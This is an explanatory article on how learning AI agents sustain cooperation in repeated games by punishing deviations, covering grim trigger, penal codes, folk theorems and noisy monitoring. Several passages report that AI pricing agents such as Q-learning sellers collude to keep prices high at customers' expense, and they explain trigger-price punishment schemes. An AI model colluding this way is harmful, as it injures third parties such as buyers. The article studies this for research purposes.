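# Sustaining cooperation among learning AI agents by punishing observed deviations

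## What does it mean to sustain cooperation by punishing deviations?

In a repeated game, the same agents face the same decision many times, and each sees what the others did in earlier rounds. Two shops that set their prices every morning are playing a repeated game, as are two software agents that trade every day. Game theorists use repeated games to explain why agents that care only about their own payoffs might still cooperate. An agent that takes advantage of its partner gains at once but loses more over the following rounds if the partner then stops cooperating.

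A deviation is a move that departs from an agent's strategy or from an understanding between the agents. A punishment is a change of play that follows a deviation and leaves the deviator worse off than continued cooperation would have. The agents can punish each other only by playing the game differently from then on, and this involves neither anger nor an outside authority.

Theorists worked out most of this for players who reason their way to a strategy. Some software agents instead learn from experience or respond to a record of past play, and it isn't obvious that threats work on them in the same way.

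### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In each cell below, the first number is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

With these payoffs, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 point and raises the other player's by 2. Defecting earns 3 instead of 2 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Two players who each maximize their own payoff will therefore both defect and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 2 each by cooperating. Neither player needs to predict the other's choice, or even know the other's payoffs, to see that defecting pays more.

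Current language models mostly defect when they play a single round. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six models this game with these payoffs, along with three similar games, and told each model to maximise its own points. In a single round, models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 defected nearly every time. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

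When players repeat a single interaction, called the stage game, and see each other's moves, each player can make its next move depend on the history, meaning the record of everything both have done so far. A strategy in the repeated game specifies a move for every possible history, including histories that the player itself would never bring about. A single round allows two strategies, while two rounds allow 32, because a strategy then needs a first move and then a second move for each of the four ways the first round might have gone.

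Two of these plans come up very often. Under grim trigger, a player cooperates until anyone defects and then defects forever. Under tit-for-tat, a player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

Neither does much good if the players know which round is the last. Both defect in that round because there is no future cooperation to protect. Since nothing they do in the round before can change that, both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Theorists therefore usually study games with no known end, and weight future payoffs by a discount factor, δ, between 0 and 1. A point earned next round is worth δ points now, and a point two rounds away is worth δ². The discount factor can also represent the probability that another round follows.

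Both readings go back to the earliest work on the game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts how Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in 1950. The players did not defect in every round. John Nash, commenting on a draft of the report, distinguished games of fixed length from games without one, pointed out that discounting future payoffs is equivalent to a fixed chance of stopping after each round, and described the strategy now called grim trigger.

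Suppose δ = 0.8, the value Tewolde and colleagues used. Each round then has an 80% chance of being followed by another, and the game lasts five rounds on average. Two players who always cooperate each earn 2 + 0.8 × 2 + 0.64 × 2 + … = 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10. If one of them instead defects against a partner playing grim trigger, it earns 3 immediately and at most 1 in each later round. Those later rounds are worth at most 5 when they begin, or 0.8 × 5 = 4 at the time of the defection, so the defector's total is at most 7. It gains one point immediately but loses at least four from future rounds. It takes more general theory than this one example to determine how large δ must be for the threat to work and how wide a range of outcomes such threats can support, which is the subject of the "folk theorem".

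### When is a threat credible?

A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most, given the other players' strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others, so nobody gains by switching alone. Repeating the game makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. At δ = 0.8, two players who both use grim trigger are in a Nash equilibrium, but so are two players who defect in every round whatever happens, because cooperating with someone who always defects only loses points.

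When two grim-trigger players meet, they cooperate forever. Rounds that follow unbroken cooperation are on-path, meaning that they occur when everyone follows their strategy, and rounds that follow a defection are off-path. A Nash equilibrium only requires that no player would gain by switching strategies at the start, so it can include off-path punishments that would hurt the player carrying them out. A partner who noticed this would have reason to doubt the threat. Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring that the strategies still form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including those with a deviation.

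Grim trigger passes this stricter test at δ = 0.8. After any defection, both players defect forever, and defecting is the best reply to a partner who will always defect. This result depends on the trigger responding to a player's own defections as well as its partner's. LSE's *Repeated Games*, a lecture summary that uses the same payoff table, distinguishes a version that reacts only to the opponent's defections. After defecting, a player using that version would go back to cooperating while its partner punished it, and would do better to defect too.

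Tit-for-tat fails, as Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, note, and the running numbers show why. Suppose both players use it and one of them has just defected, once. The other is now supposed to retaliate. If it does, the two fall out of step, each copying the other's previous move, and the retaliating player earns 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on, worth about 8.3 in total. If it lets the defection pass and cooperates, both are back to 2 per round straight away, worth 10. The retaliator would rather not retaliate. (None of this makes tit-for-tat a bad strategy in practice; it did famously well in computer tournaments. The trouble is only that its threat isn't one a calculating player would want to carry out against another tit-for-tat player.)

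Subgame perfection does not address what an agent should believe about its partner after the partner makes a move that its supposed strategy ruled out. This is a separate and harder problem.

These definitions apply whether or not the cooperation is welcome. The mechanism that lets two agents share a resource peacefully can also let two sellers keep prices high at their customers' expense. For this reason, Conitzer and Oesterheld, who mostly want AI agents to cooperate, make an exception for pricing algorithms. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) reserves "collusion" for cases where agents earn more than their Nash payoffs while a third party ends up worse off than at the Nash outcome. Economists often add a condition about how the agents achieve this. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020)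 count high prices as collusion only if a scheme of rewards and punishments sustains them, because otherwise the sellers might simply have failed to work out what was best for them.

### Learning by training

An equilibrium describes players who are already playing best responses to each other, but not how they came to do so. A learning agent typically starts without knowing its partner's strategy, and sometimes without knowing the payoffs.

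Reinforcement learners adjust their behaviour according to the rewards they receive. The simplest kind relevant here uses Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. The agent keeps a table with one entry, Q(s,a), for each situation s and each action a it can take there. The entry is a running estimate of the long-run discounted reward from taking that action now and acting as well as possible afterwards. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the situation can be simply what both players did last round. The table then has eight entries, one for each of two actions in each of four situations.

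Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, study this small learner. If it always takes the action with the higher entry, its table amounts to one of 16 strategies. One of these is grim trigger, which cooperates after mutual cooperation and defects in the other three situations. One round of memory is enough to make the punishment permanent, because the strategy also defects after mutual defection.

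After each round the agent changes one entry, the one for the action it just took:

Q(s,a) ← (1−α)Q(s,a) + α[r + δ max Q(s′,·)]

Here r is the reward the agent just received, s′ is its new situation, and max Q(s′,·) is the highest entry for that situation. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the new evidence moves the old estimate.

For a numerical step, let α = 0.1 and δ = 0.8, and let the partner play grim trigger. Both cooperated last round. The learner's entries for that situation are 10 for cooperating and 8 for defecting. It tries defecting and earns 3. It is now in the situation "I defected, my partner cooperated", where its highest entry is 5, the correct value of earning 1 per round from here on. The bracket comes to 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, and the entry for defecting moves from 8 to 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 7 = 7.9. The other seven entries stay as they were. If the learner came back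 and defected in the same circumstances ten times in all, the entry would reach about 7.35, still short of the true value of 7. (Meylahn and Schäfer multiply rewards by 1 − δ, which puts every entry on the scale of a single round's payoff; the comparisons between actions come out the same.)

An agent that always took the action with the highest entry might never discover that another action was better. So Q-learners explore, which means they sometimes make a random move to see what reward it brings. In the usual scheme, "ε-greedy", the agent takes the highest-valued action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks among all its actions at random. Exploring lowers the agent's reward whenever the random move is a bad one, but Q-learning depends on it. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to the correct values if, among other conditions, the agent tries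 every action in every situation infinitely often. Their proof also assumes that the rules of the environment stay fixed. A partner that is also learning breaks that assumption, and as Calvano and colleagues point out, there is then no guarantee that two Q-learners will settle at all, let alone on an equilibrium. They often do settle in simulations, though it can take hundreds of thousands of rounds.

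### Learning from the history in the prompt

A language-model agent instead gets its moves from a large language model that reads a description of the game and a record of play. In their experiments, Tewolde and colleagues give the model the rules and payoffs, with neutral labels for the actions rather than "cooperate" and "defect". They also tell it that its moves will be visible to the same partner in future rounds and that another round follows with 80% probability. The prompt then lists what each player did in up to the last three rounds, and the model answers with a probability for each action.

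The model's weights, the numbers set by training, don't change during the game. Only the text it reads changes, but a single line recording a defection can be enough to make it behave very differently. In an early experiment from *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 never cooperated again after its partner defected once, even though the partner cooperated in every other round.

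People use "learning" to mean two things. Training changes the agent itself, usually over many games, and the change remains when the agent meets a new player. In-context learning is adaptation to the history in the prompt, which can happen within a few rounds and disappears when the history is removed.

One agent can do both. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained sequence models, which are networks that take in the whole record of a game as it unfolds. The agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against a wide variety of opponents and had to work out from the play whom they were facing, because the opponents were not identified. When the researchers later froze the weights of one such agent, it still learned from the history of each game and adapted to its opponent.

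### Why threats are hard to learn about

A threat that works is one that nobody has to carry out, so an agent that learns from experience gets little experience of it.

Suppose an agent and its partner have both cooperated for a thousand rounds. The partner might be playing grim trigger, or it might be a player that always cooperates. The record would be the same in both cases, and more rounds of mutual cooperation won't help the agent tell them apart. Yet the best responses are opposite. At δ = 0.8, the agent should keep cooperating with a grim-trigger player, which is worth 10, but it should always defect against a player that always cooperates, which is worth 15.

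The Q-learning rule has the same difficulty. In the numerical step above, the punishment entered the calculation only through the 5, the learner's estimate of how well it will do after defecting. Suppose the learner has hardly ever been in that situation and its estimate is still 10, which is too high. Then the bracket comes to 3 + 0.8 × 10 = 11, and the value of defecting rises from 8 to 8.3 when it should fall, since defecting has just set off a punishment. The learner needs to spend time being punished before the table can reflect how much punishment lowers its payoffs.

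Exploration supplies some of that experience, but it also disrupts cooperation. Suppose two learners' tables both amount to grim trigger, and each explores with ε = 0.1, so that each makes the unintended move in 5% of rounds. One accidental defection ends the cooperation, which resumes only when both accidentally cooperate in the same round, a 1-in-400 event. If their strategies stayed fixed, they would cooperate with each other in only about one round in forty, so they would experience plenty of punishment but little of the cooperation it is meant to protect.

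Agents that learn by building a predictive model of their partners run into a related problem. Spiegler (2025), in *Machine-Learning to Trust*, points out that machine-learning methods that penalise complexity tend to treat rare events as unimportant and group them with more common ones. That is sensible for prediction, but how a partner would respond to a defection can be the most important fact about that partner precisely when defections almost never happen. A language model's training data at least includes descriptions of retaliation, but these don't establish whether its current partner would retaliate.

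Long-lasting cooperation among learning agents is therefore weak evidence that the threat of punishment sustains it. The agents may have learned that deviating doesn't benefit them, or they may have stopped trying it. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) argues that high prices among Q-learning sellers in a simulated market survive "because deviation is never tried, not because it would not pay".

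## When is the threat of punishment enough, in theory?

### How patient do the agents need to be?

At δ = 0.8, defecting on a grim-trigger partner is worth at most 7 points and cooperating is worth 10. The same comparison with δ left open gives the lowest discount factor at which the threat works. Cooperating forever is worth 2/(1 − δ), and defecting is worth at most 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

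2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. Northwestern University's *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a course handout that uses the same payoffs, finds the same threshold. If δ is the chance of another round, a game that lasts two rounds on average is long enough.

The threshold depends on how much a defector gains and how much each round of punishment takes away. In general, δ must be at least the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss per round, which here is 1/(1 + 1). Burkov and Chaib-draa (2013), in *Repeated games for multiagent systems*, use a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual defection pays 0 instead of 1. Punishment then costs 2 points a round, and the threshold falls to 1/3. (They also think that artificial agents fit the "chance of another round" reading of δ better than the "impatience" reading. It's doubtful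 that a machine should value the future as people do, but any machine can break down at any moment.)

No other threat would sustain cooperation among less patient agents, because a player can guarantee itself 1 point a round by always defecting, and grim trigger already holds a defector down to that. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, give a prisoner's dilemma with the same threshold. When the discount factor is below 1/2, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect in every round, but at exactly 1/2 there are many others, including permanent cooperation.

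### How long does the punishment need to last?

At δ = 0.8, the players can deter defection with two rounds of punishment instead of punishing forever. Suppose that after a defection both players defect for a fixed number of rounds and then go back to cooperating. The defector gains 1 point from defecting and loses 1 point in each round of punishment. Discounted to the time of the defection, the loss from one round is 0.8 points, which is too small to offset the gain. The loss from two rounds is 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44 points, which is enough.

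| Rounds of mutual defection | Cost to the defector at δ = 0.8 | Lowest δ at which it deters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | none below 1 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 0.618 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 0.544 |
| Forever | 4.00 | 0.5 |

Most of the benefit of a longer punishment comes early. Going from two rounds to three lowers the threshold by about 0.07, and all further rounds combined lower it by less than 0.05. Short punishments also do less damage when triggered by accident, which matters once agents can misread each other's moves.

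The table assumes that the defector defects during its own punishment. A single round of punishment can be enough if the defector has to cooperate through it, earning 0 while its partner earns 3. The defector then loses 2 points in the next round, or 1.6 after discounting at δ = 0.8. Tit-for-tat works this way, since a defector restores cooperation by cooperating once while its partner retaliates. But both players have to be willing to carry out these moves.

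### Checking a threat one move at a time

A strategy covers infinitely many histories, and a player could depart from it in infinitely many ways, but the one-shot deviation principle makes it possible to check them all. It states that a set of strategies is subgame-perfect exactly when no player, after any history, can gain by changing one move and then returning to its strategy. Returning means following whatever the strategy prescribes for the new history, so a grim-trigger player that has just defected once will go on defecting.

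To see why checking single changes is enough, suppose that some longer departure raises a player's payoff. Discounting makes the distant future worth almost nothing, so a departure with only finitely many changed moves must raise it too. If the last of those changed moves is an improvement by itself, then a single change is profitable. If it isn't, the player can drop it and still gain from the remaining changes. Repeating this eventually leads to a single profitable change.

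Grim trigger needs two checks, one for when everyone has cooperated so far and one for when someone has defected. Tit-for-tat needs four, because its next move depends on what each player did in the last round. The table gives these four checks for δ = 0.8, with both players otherwise using tit-for-tat.

| Last round | Tit-for-tat's move | Value of that move | Value of the other move | Tit-for-tat's move is best if |
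|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Cooperate | 10 | 8.3 | δ ≥ 1/2 |
| Only the player itself defected | Cooperate | 6.7 | 5 | δ ≥ 1/2 |
| Only the partner defected | Defect | 8.3 | 10 | δ ≤ 1/2 |
| Both defected | Defect | 5 | 6.7 | δ ≤ 1/2 |

All four conditions hold only at δ = 1/2, where the two moves have equal payoffs in every row. At any higher δ, two tit-for-tat players are still in a Nash equilibrium, since neither would want to defect first. But players that patient would also rather return to mutual cooperation than retaliate against a defection.

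### Punishing those who fail to punish

A small change to tit-for-tat solves this. After a defection, the offender cooperates for one round while the other player defects, and then both cooperate again. If the offender defects during its punishment, the punishment starts over. If the other player fails to punish, that player becomes the offender and is punished in the same way.

At δ = 0.8, a player about to be punished expects 0 now and 10 from the next round on, worth 8. The one-shot checks then go as follows:

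- While both are cooperating, carrying on is worth 10, and defecting is worth 3 + 0.8 × 8 = 9.4.
- For the offender, accepting the punishment is worth 8, and defecting again is worth 1 + 0.8 × 8 = 7.4.
- For the punisher, punishing is worth 3 + 0.8 × 10 = 11, and letting the offence pass is worth 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 8.4.

No player gains by changing a move in any of these situations, so the threat is credible. This holds for every δ of at least 1/2. These players need no more patience than under grim trigger, and they lose only one round of cooperation to a defection.

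The scheme is an example of what Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, called a simple penal code. A code for n players consists of n + 1 planned sequences of moves, called paths, with one for normal play and one for punishing each player. Whenever a single player deviates from the current path, everyone switches to the start of that player's punishment. This rule also applies during punishments, so a player who fails to punish when it should is punished in turn. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* restates Abreu's test for whether such a code is subgame-perfect. The code passes if, at every point on every path, no player could gain more by deviating once than it would lose by going to the start of its punishment.

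Abreu proved that if some subgame-perfect equilibrium without randomised moves supports a path of play, a simple penal code supports it too. With discounting, each player has a worst equilibrium, which the others can threaten to play after any deviation by that player, large or small. Sellers who want to keep prices high, for instance, can punish a seller the same way for a small price cut as for a large one.

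If players choose their moves at the same time within each round, the punishment need not depend on which deviation a player made. *When the Punishment Must Fit the Crime* (Mailath, Nocke and White, 2004) shows that this can fail when players move in turn. In one of its examples, the first player can either cooperate or divide a bribe of 10 between two others, who then decide whether to accept. To deter the bribe, both must be willing to refuse it, and each will refuse only if the next period makes up for what it turned down. A fixed response to all bribes would have to give each of them 10 in the next period, because either could have been offered the whole bribe, but there are only 10 points to share. The players can therefore deter the bribe only if the next period's division depends on how the refused bribe was divided. This could matter for software agents, many of which make offers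 and wait for replies.

### The folk theorem

Threats can support many outcomes besides permanent mutual cooperation. The general result, called the folk theorem, concerns the average payoff per round, which is the discounted total multiplied by 1 − δ. With this scaling, a player who earns 2 in every round averages 2.

A combination of average payoffs is feasible if it is a weighted average of the cells in the payoff table. It is individually rational if each player gets at least its minmax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. In the running example, the minmax payoff is 1. Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994) note in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games* that the payoffs of any equilibrium must meet both conditions. Surprisingly, the conditions are also nearly sufficient. For any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than its minmax,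 there is usually a discount factor above which some subgame-perfect equilibrium yields them.

The threat of punishment can also sustain lopsided arrangements. Suppose A and B cooperate for three rounds, then A defects in the fourth while B still cooperates, and the pattern repeats. Any departure from it leads to permanent defection. At a discount factor of δ = 0.8, A's total payoff is about 10.9 and B's is about 8.3. B is most tempted to defect in the round just before it is exploited, but staying is then worth 7.29 and defecting only 7, so the arrangement is an equilibrium. If A defected every third round instead, staying would be worth only 6.72 at that point and B would defect, unless δ were about 0.83 or more. *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games* makes the general point that at any fixed δ below 1, some individually rational payoffs typically cannot be achieved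 in equilibrium.

James Friedman published an early version in 1971, in which players who see a deviation switch to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game forever. It therefore covers only outcomes that everyone prefers to that equilibrium. This is no real restriction in the prisoner's dilemma, because mutual defection is already the worst that the players can impose on each other. It matters more in other games, such as one where two firms choose how much to produce. Fudenberg and Maskin note that Friedman's version doesn't establish that one of these firms could keep the larger share that a first mover would take.

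Harsher punishments can support more outcomes, but they may hurt the punisher. In one of Fudenberg and Maskin's two-player games, a player can hold its partner to a payoff of 0 only by accepting −2 itself in every round. To make that worthwhile, the partner would have to threaten an even longer punishment for failing to punish, backed by a still longer one for failing to carry out that threat, and so on. Such a chain can work without discounting, but it can't work when players discount future payoffs, because distant rounds count for too little.

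Their proof for two players gets around this by making both players punish at once:

1. Choose a sequence of moves that gives the desired average payoffs.
2. After any deviation, have each player make the move that limits the other most, for a fixed number of rounds, and then return to the sequence.
3. Make this phase long enough to cost more than anyone could gain from a single deviation.
4. If anyone deviates during the phase, start it again.

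Players go through with the punishment phase because any deviation restarts it. A player who deviates during the phase gets at most its minmax payoff in that round and delays the return to better payoffs. If δ is close enough to 1, waiting for that return is worth more than the minmax payoff, so the player prefers to complete the phase.

With three or more players, the threat to hold a deviator to its minmax payoff, the lowest the others can force on it, may not be credible. Suppose three players each pick one of two options, and all of them earn 1 if the picks agree and 0 if they don't. Any two can hold the third to 0 by picking differently from each other, but they also get 0, and nobody can reward them later without rewarding the third player too. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game gives each player an average payoff of at least 1/4,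 even though the minmax is 0. For games with three or more players, they therefore assume that payoffs can vary independently enough for the punishers to receive a small bonus afterwards. Abreu and colleagues later showed that a weaker condition is enough.

### When partners change every round

Tewolde and colleagues extend the argument to agents that may never meet again. Their Theorem 1 starts from a Nash equilibrium of the stage game and a combination of moves that every player prefers to it. If the chance of another round is high enough, some subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the players the payoffs of the better combination. For a fixed set of players the proof is grim trigger, much as in Friedman's version. The theorem also covers a reputation system in which players get new partners every round and can look up each partner's past. (Two other arrangements in the theorem, mediators and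 binding contracts, don't need repetition at all.)

The reputation proof uses a rule known as standing. Everyone starts in good standing, and a player loses it permanently by failing to cooperate when its partners were all in good standing. Players cooperate when everyone in the match is in good standing and defect otherwise. Defecting on a player in bad standing does not hurt a player's own standing, so players have no reason to avoid punishing.

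To apply the rule, players need to know about their partners' past partners. Suppose an agent looks up its new partner and finds a defection. The partner may have cheated someone in good standing, or it may have been punishing a cheat as the rule requires. To tell which, the agent needs the record of the player its partner defected against, and to judge that record, it needs the records of that player's earlier partners, and so on. The proof therefore assumes a complete history.

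If the record covers only the partner's own past matches, or goes back only a fixed number of rounds, Tewolde and colleagues prove only that cooperation is a Nash equilibrium. The threat of punishment would still deter, but carrying it out might not be in the punisher's interest. In their experiments, language models saw only the last three rounds, so only this weaker guarantee applied.

### What the theory leaves open

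Constant defection is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no matter how patient the players are. Tewolde and colleagues point out that this holds under all of their arrangements. It counts as a penal code in which normal play and every punishment are constant defection.

A known last round doesn't determine whether players cooperate either, although reasoning backward from that round seems to rule out cooperation. Fudenberg and Maskin consider players who think there is a small chance that their partner is committed to something like grim trigger regardless of its interests. Applying their calculation to the running example's payoffs, without discounting, a 5% chance is enough to make an ordinary player cooperate whenever at least 60 rounds remain. But the outcome depends on what kind of commitment the players suspect, and by varying it, Fudenberg and Maskin can support approximately any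 outcome that the folk theorem allows in a two-player game.

Having so many equilibria is a practical problem because two players can each follow a strategy from a good equilibrium and still do badly together. Suppose A expects to exploit B in every fourth round, as in the arrangement above, while B plays ordinary grim trigger. They cooperate for three rounds. In the fourth, A defects, believing the arrangement allows it, but B sees a betrayal and defects in the fifth. A sees that as a betrayal too, and both defect forever from the sixth round on. At δ = 0.8, A gets about 8.1 and B about 7.7. Both would have done better if they had agreed on either arrangement.

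The proofs take the agents' strategies as given and show that no agent has a reason to abandon its own. They don't explain how agents that start out ignorant of each other's strategies would arrive at a matching pair. According to Burkov and Chaib-draa, most of the learning algorithms that computer scientists had designed for repeated games by 2013 settled on play that ignores history, such as constant defection. An agent that plays this way cannot punish a deviation.

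## What must agents observe for punishment to work?

The proofs so far assume perfect monitoring, which means that after every round each player sees exactly what all the others did. When someone defects, every player knows that the others saw it too, so they can all start punishing in the same round. If they instead see a noisy public signal, such as a market price, they can't be sure that anyone defected, but they still agree on when to punish. If each player gets its own private signal, they may not agree even on that.

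### Mistakes that everyone can see

Noise can occur even when agents see every move, because an agent that means to cooperate may defect by accident. Its partner sees the defection but not the intention to cooperate.

Under grim trigger, a single error ends cooperation for good. If each of two players errs in 1% of rounds, at least one of them errs in 1 − 0.99² = 1.99% of rounds, so the first error comes after about 50 rounds on average. At δ = 0.8, most games finish long before that, and only about 9% contain an error. At δ = 0.99, about two thirds do. Grim trigger is therefore most fragile in long relationships, where its threat is also strongest.

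Tit-for-tat isn't much better, because one error starts a run of alternating retaliation that lasts until another error ends it. If accidental cooperation is as likely as accidental defection, then when two tit-for-tat players meet, each player cooperates in only half of all rounds in the long run, however rare the errors are.

One remedy is to limit the length of the punishment. With two rounds of mutual defection after each error, the players in this example spend only about 4% of their time punishing. But a defector now loses only 1.44 points from the punishment instead of 4, so if defecting gained 1.5 points, the players would need a third round to deter it.

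Another remedy is generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes cooperates after a defection instead of retaliating. At δ = 0.8, a defector gains 1 point and loses 1.6 if retaliation is certain. If the partner forgives with probability g, the expected loss is 1.6 × (1 − g), which exceeds the gain only if g is below 3/8. Forgiving 30% of defections leaves an expected loss of 1.12 points, only slightly more than the gain, but two players who do this cooperate in about 97% of rounds with a 1% error rate.

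Both remedies treat accidents and exploitation alike. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) calls generous tit-for-tat "engineered forgiveness" and instead studies agents that try to infer what their partner meant to do. When two of these agents interact, both fail beyond a certain level of noise.

### Punishing when nobody has cheated

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) applies the idea to a cartel. Each firm has agreed to limit its output but cannot see what the others produce. They all see the market price, which falls if a firm overproduces or if demand is weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all return to competitive output for a fixed period and then resume the cartel.

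In equilibrium no firm cheats, so the firms know that every price war follows a fall in demand. They have to fight these price wars anyway, because cheating would become profitable if they excused low prices.

Suppose, with the running payoffs, that the price is low in 10% of rounds when both players cooperate and in 60% when one defects. Defecting gains 1 point and raises the chance of punishment by 50 percentage points, so at δ = 0.8 the punishment must reduce a player's payoff by at least 1/(0.8 × 0.5) = 2.5 points, discounted to the round it begins. This takes five rounds of mutual defection, compared with two under perfect monitoring. While both players cooperate, the price is low once every ten rounds on average, so over a long game they spend a third of their time punishing each other, although neither has defected except as punishment. Cooperation is then worth about 8.9 points to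 each of them instead of 10.

If a defection raised the chance of a low price only to 40%, even permanent punishment would not deter it. More patience would help here, since patient players can make do with poorer information. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, give a general limit on this trade-off. Wolitzky (2024), in *Topics in Repeated Games*, a set of lecture slides, puts it as follows:

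gain from deviating ≤ √( δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of payoffs on-path )

Detectability measures how much a deviation changes the probabilities of the signals. The last term appears because deterrence requires payoffs to depend on the signals. If players who don't deviate can also produce bad signals, punishment must sometimes lower their payoffs too, as in Green and Porter's price wars. Acting more often doesn't solve this problem, because players who move every minute instead of every day discount less between moves but also learn less from each move.

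Sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation despite noise in a public signal, provided the signal is informative enough about who did what. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin showed this in 1994 by extending the folk theorem to public signals. Simple learning agents may also be able to cooperate despite noise. *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Calvano and colleagues in which Q-learning sellers colluded despite demand shocks they could not observe.

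### Private signals

Now suppose two sellers can offer secret discounts and each sees only its own sales. A seller with poor sales may suspect its rival of discounting, but the rival doesn't know that the seller's sales were poor. If the seller punishes the rival, the punishment looks unprovoked. Kandori's *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (2001) traces the difficulty of these games to this lack of common information.

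Very accurate signals are much less useful than perfect ones, at least for grim trigger. Suppose A and B both use it, and each independently misreads the other's move in 1% of rounds. If A sees a defection in the first round, A must have misread the move, because grim trigger always cooperates in that round. A's mistake carries no information about what B saw, so there is still a 99% chance that B saw cooperation and will cooperate again. Continuing to cooperate is worth nearly 10 points to A, while starting the punishment is worth about 7, so A ignores the signal. But B can work this out in advance, and if it expects A to ignore signals of defection, it will defect in the first round.

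The argument doesn't depend on the 1%. An error rate of one in a million has the same effect, because A assigns a probability of zero to a real defection. Hitoshi Matsushima proved a general version in *On the theory of repeated games with private information* (1991). It rests on three conditions:

- The players' signals are independent of each other, given their moves.
- The players do not randomise.
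- A player behaves the same way after any two histories that give it the same beliefs about what the others have seen and done.

If the stage game has a single equilibrium, as the prisoner's dilemma does, players who meet these conditions can only play that equilibrium in every round. *The Analogical Foundations of Cooperation* (Jehiel and Samuelson, 2023) describes how later work avoided this result by dropping one condition or another.

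If the signals are correlated, a player that sees a defection can expect that its partner saw the same thing, so the players can again coordinate punishment. If the players randomise at the start between grim trigger and constant defection, a bad signal becomes evidence that the partner is a defector.

A third approach makes the players' beliefs irrelevant. In the example with 1% misreadings, suppose each player always cooperates after a good signal and cooperates with a probability of about 36% after a bad one. A defection then lowers the partner's chance of cooperating next round by 62.5 percentage points, so the defector loses 0.8 × 2 × 0.625 = 1 point, exactly what it gained by defecting. Each player is therefore indifferent between its two moves, whatever the other has seen, and is willing to follow the rule. The two cooperate in about 98% of rounds. This rule is generous tit-for-tat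 with the highest chance of forgiveness that still deters defection. Its weakness is that players have no reason to prefer either move, and Wolitzky asks why they would let an irrelevant signal decide when any slight change in their tastes could decide instead.

Very inaccurate signals can work too if players collect enough of them. *Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Matsushima, 2004) proved a folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma with independent signals of any accuracy. *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2012) illustrates the idea with a player who sees a good signal on 60% of days if its partner cooperates and on 30% if it defects. One day's signal is weak evidence, but over a year the player should see about 219 good days if its partner cooperates and 110 if it defects, and chance typically moves either total by only about nine days.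 Independence matters because a partner that could tell the total was already high enough to avoid punishment would stop cooperating for the rest of the year. *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2022) extended the folk theorem to almost all two-player games with sufficiently rich private signals, without any communication.

These proofs show that suitable strategies exist, but some of the strategies are very intricate. Jehiel and Samuelson's own solution is less demanding. Players learn about opponents from a record of earlier games, which lists moves but not private signals. No data set could cover every possible history, so a player sorts histories into two groups, those with no defection so far and those with at least one. In the paper's small illustrative record, players cooperated 5/8 of the time in the first group and 1/4 of the time in the second. A player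 who applies these averages to its current partner will expect its own defection to make the partner less cooperative, even though the partner can't observe that defection directly. This model is wrong, but it can give the player a reason to cooperate. Spiegler's concern was that a learner with a coarse model would miss a real punishment, whereas here the coarse model leads the learner to expect one.

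### Not knowing whom to punish

Players may also see a defection without knowing who is responsible. In a large population whose members meet at random and anonymously, they can respond by punishing everybody. Anyone who meets a defector starts defecting too, and the defection spreads until it reaches the player who began it. Wolitzky's lecture covers proofs that this can sustain cooperation among patient players, but also shows that it is fragile. Without some forgiveness, one mistaken defection eventually spreads to the whole population. Even with forgiveness, a few members who always defect are a problem.

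*Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of this problem for language models that give advice. A few providers each advise many clients, who meet at random to play a game and always follow the advice. Each provider wants to maximize its own clients' total earnings. After every round, it sees the moves in its clients' games, which is enough to work out how often each move occurred in the whole population. It doesn't see which provider advised whom, though everyone knows each provider's share of the clients in each role.

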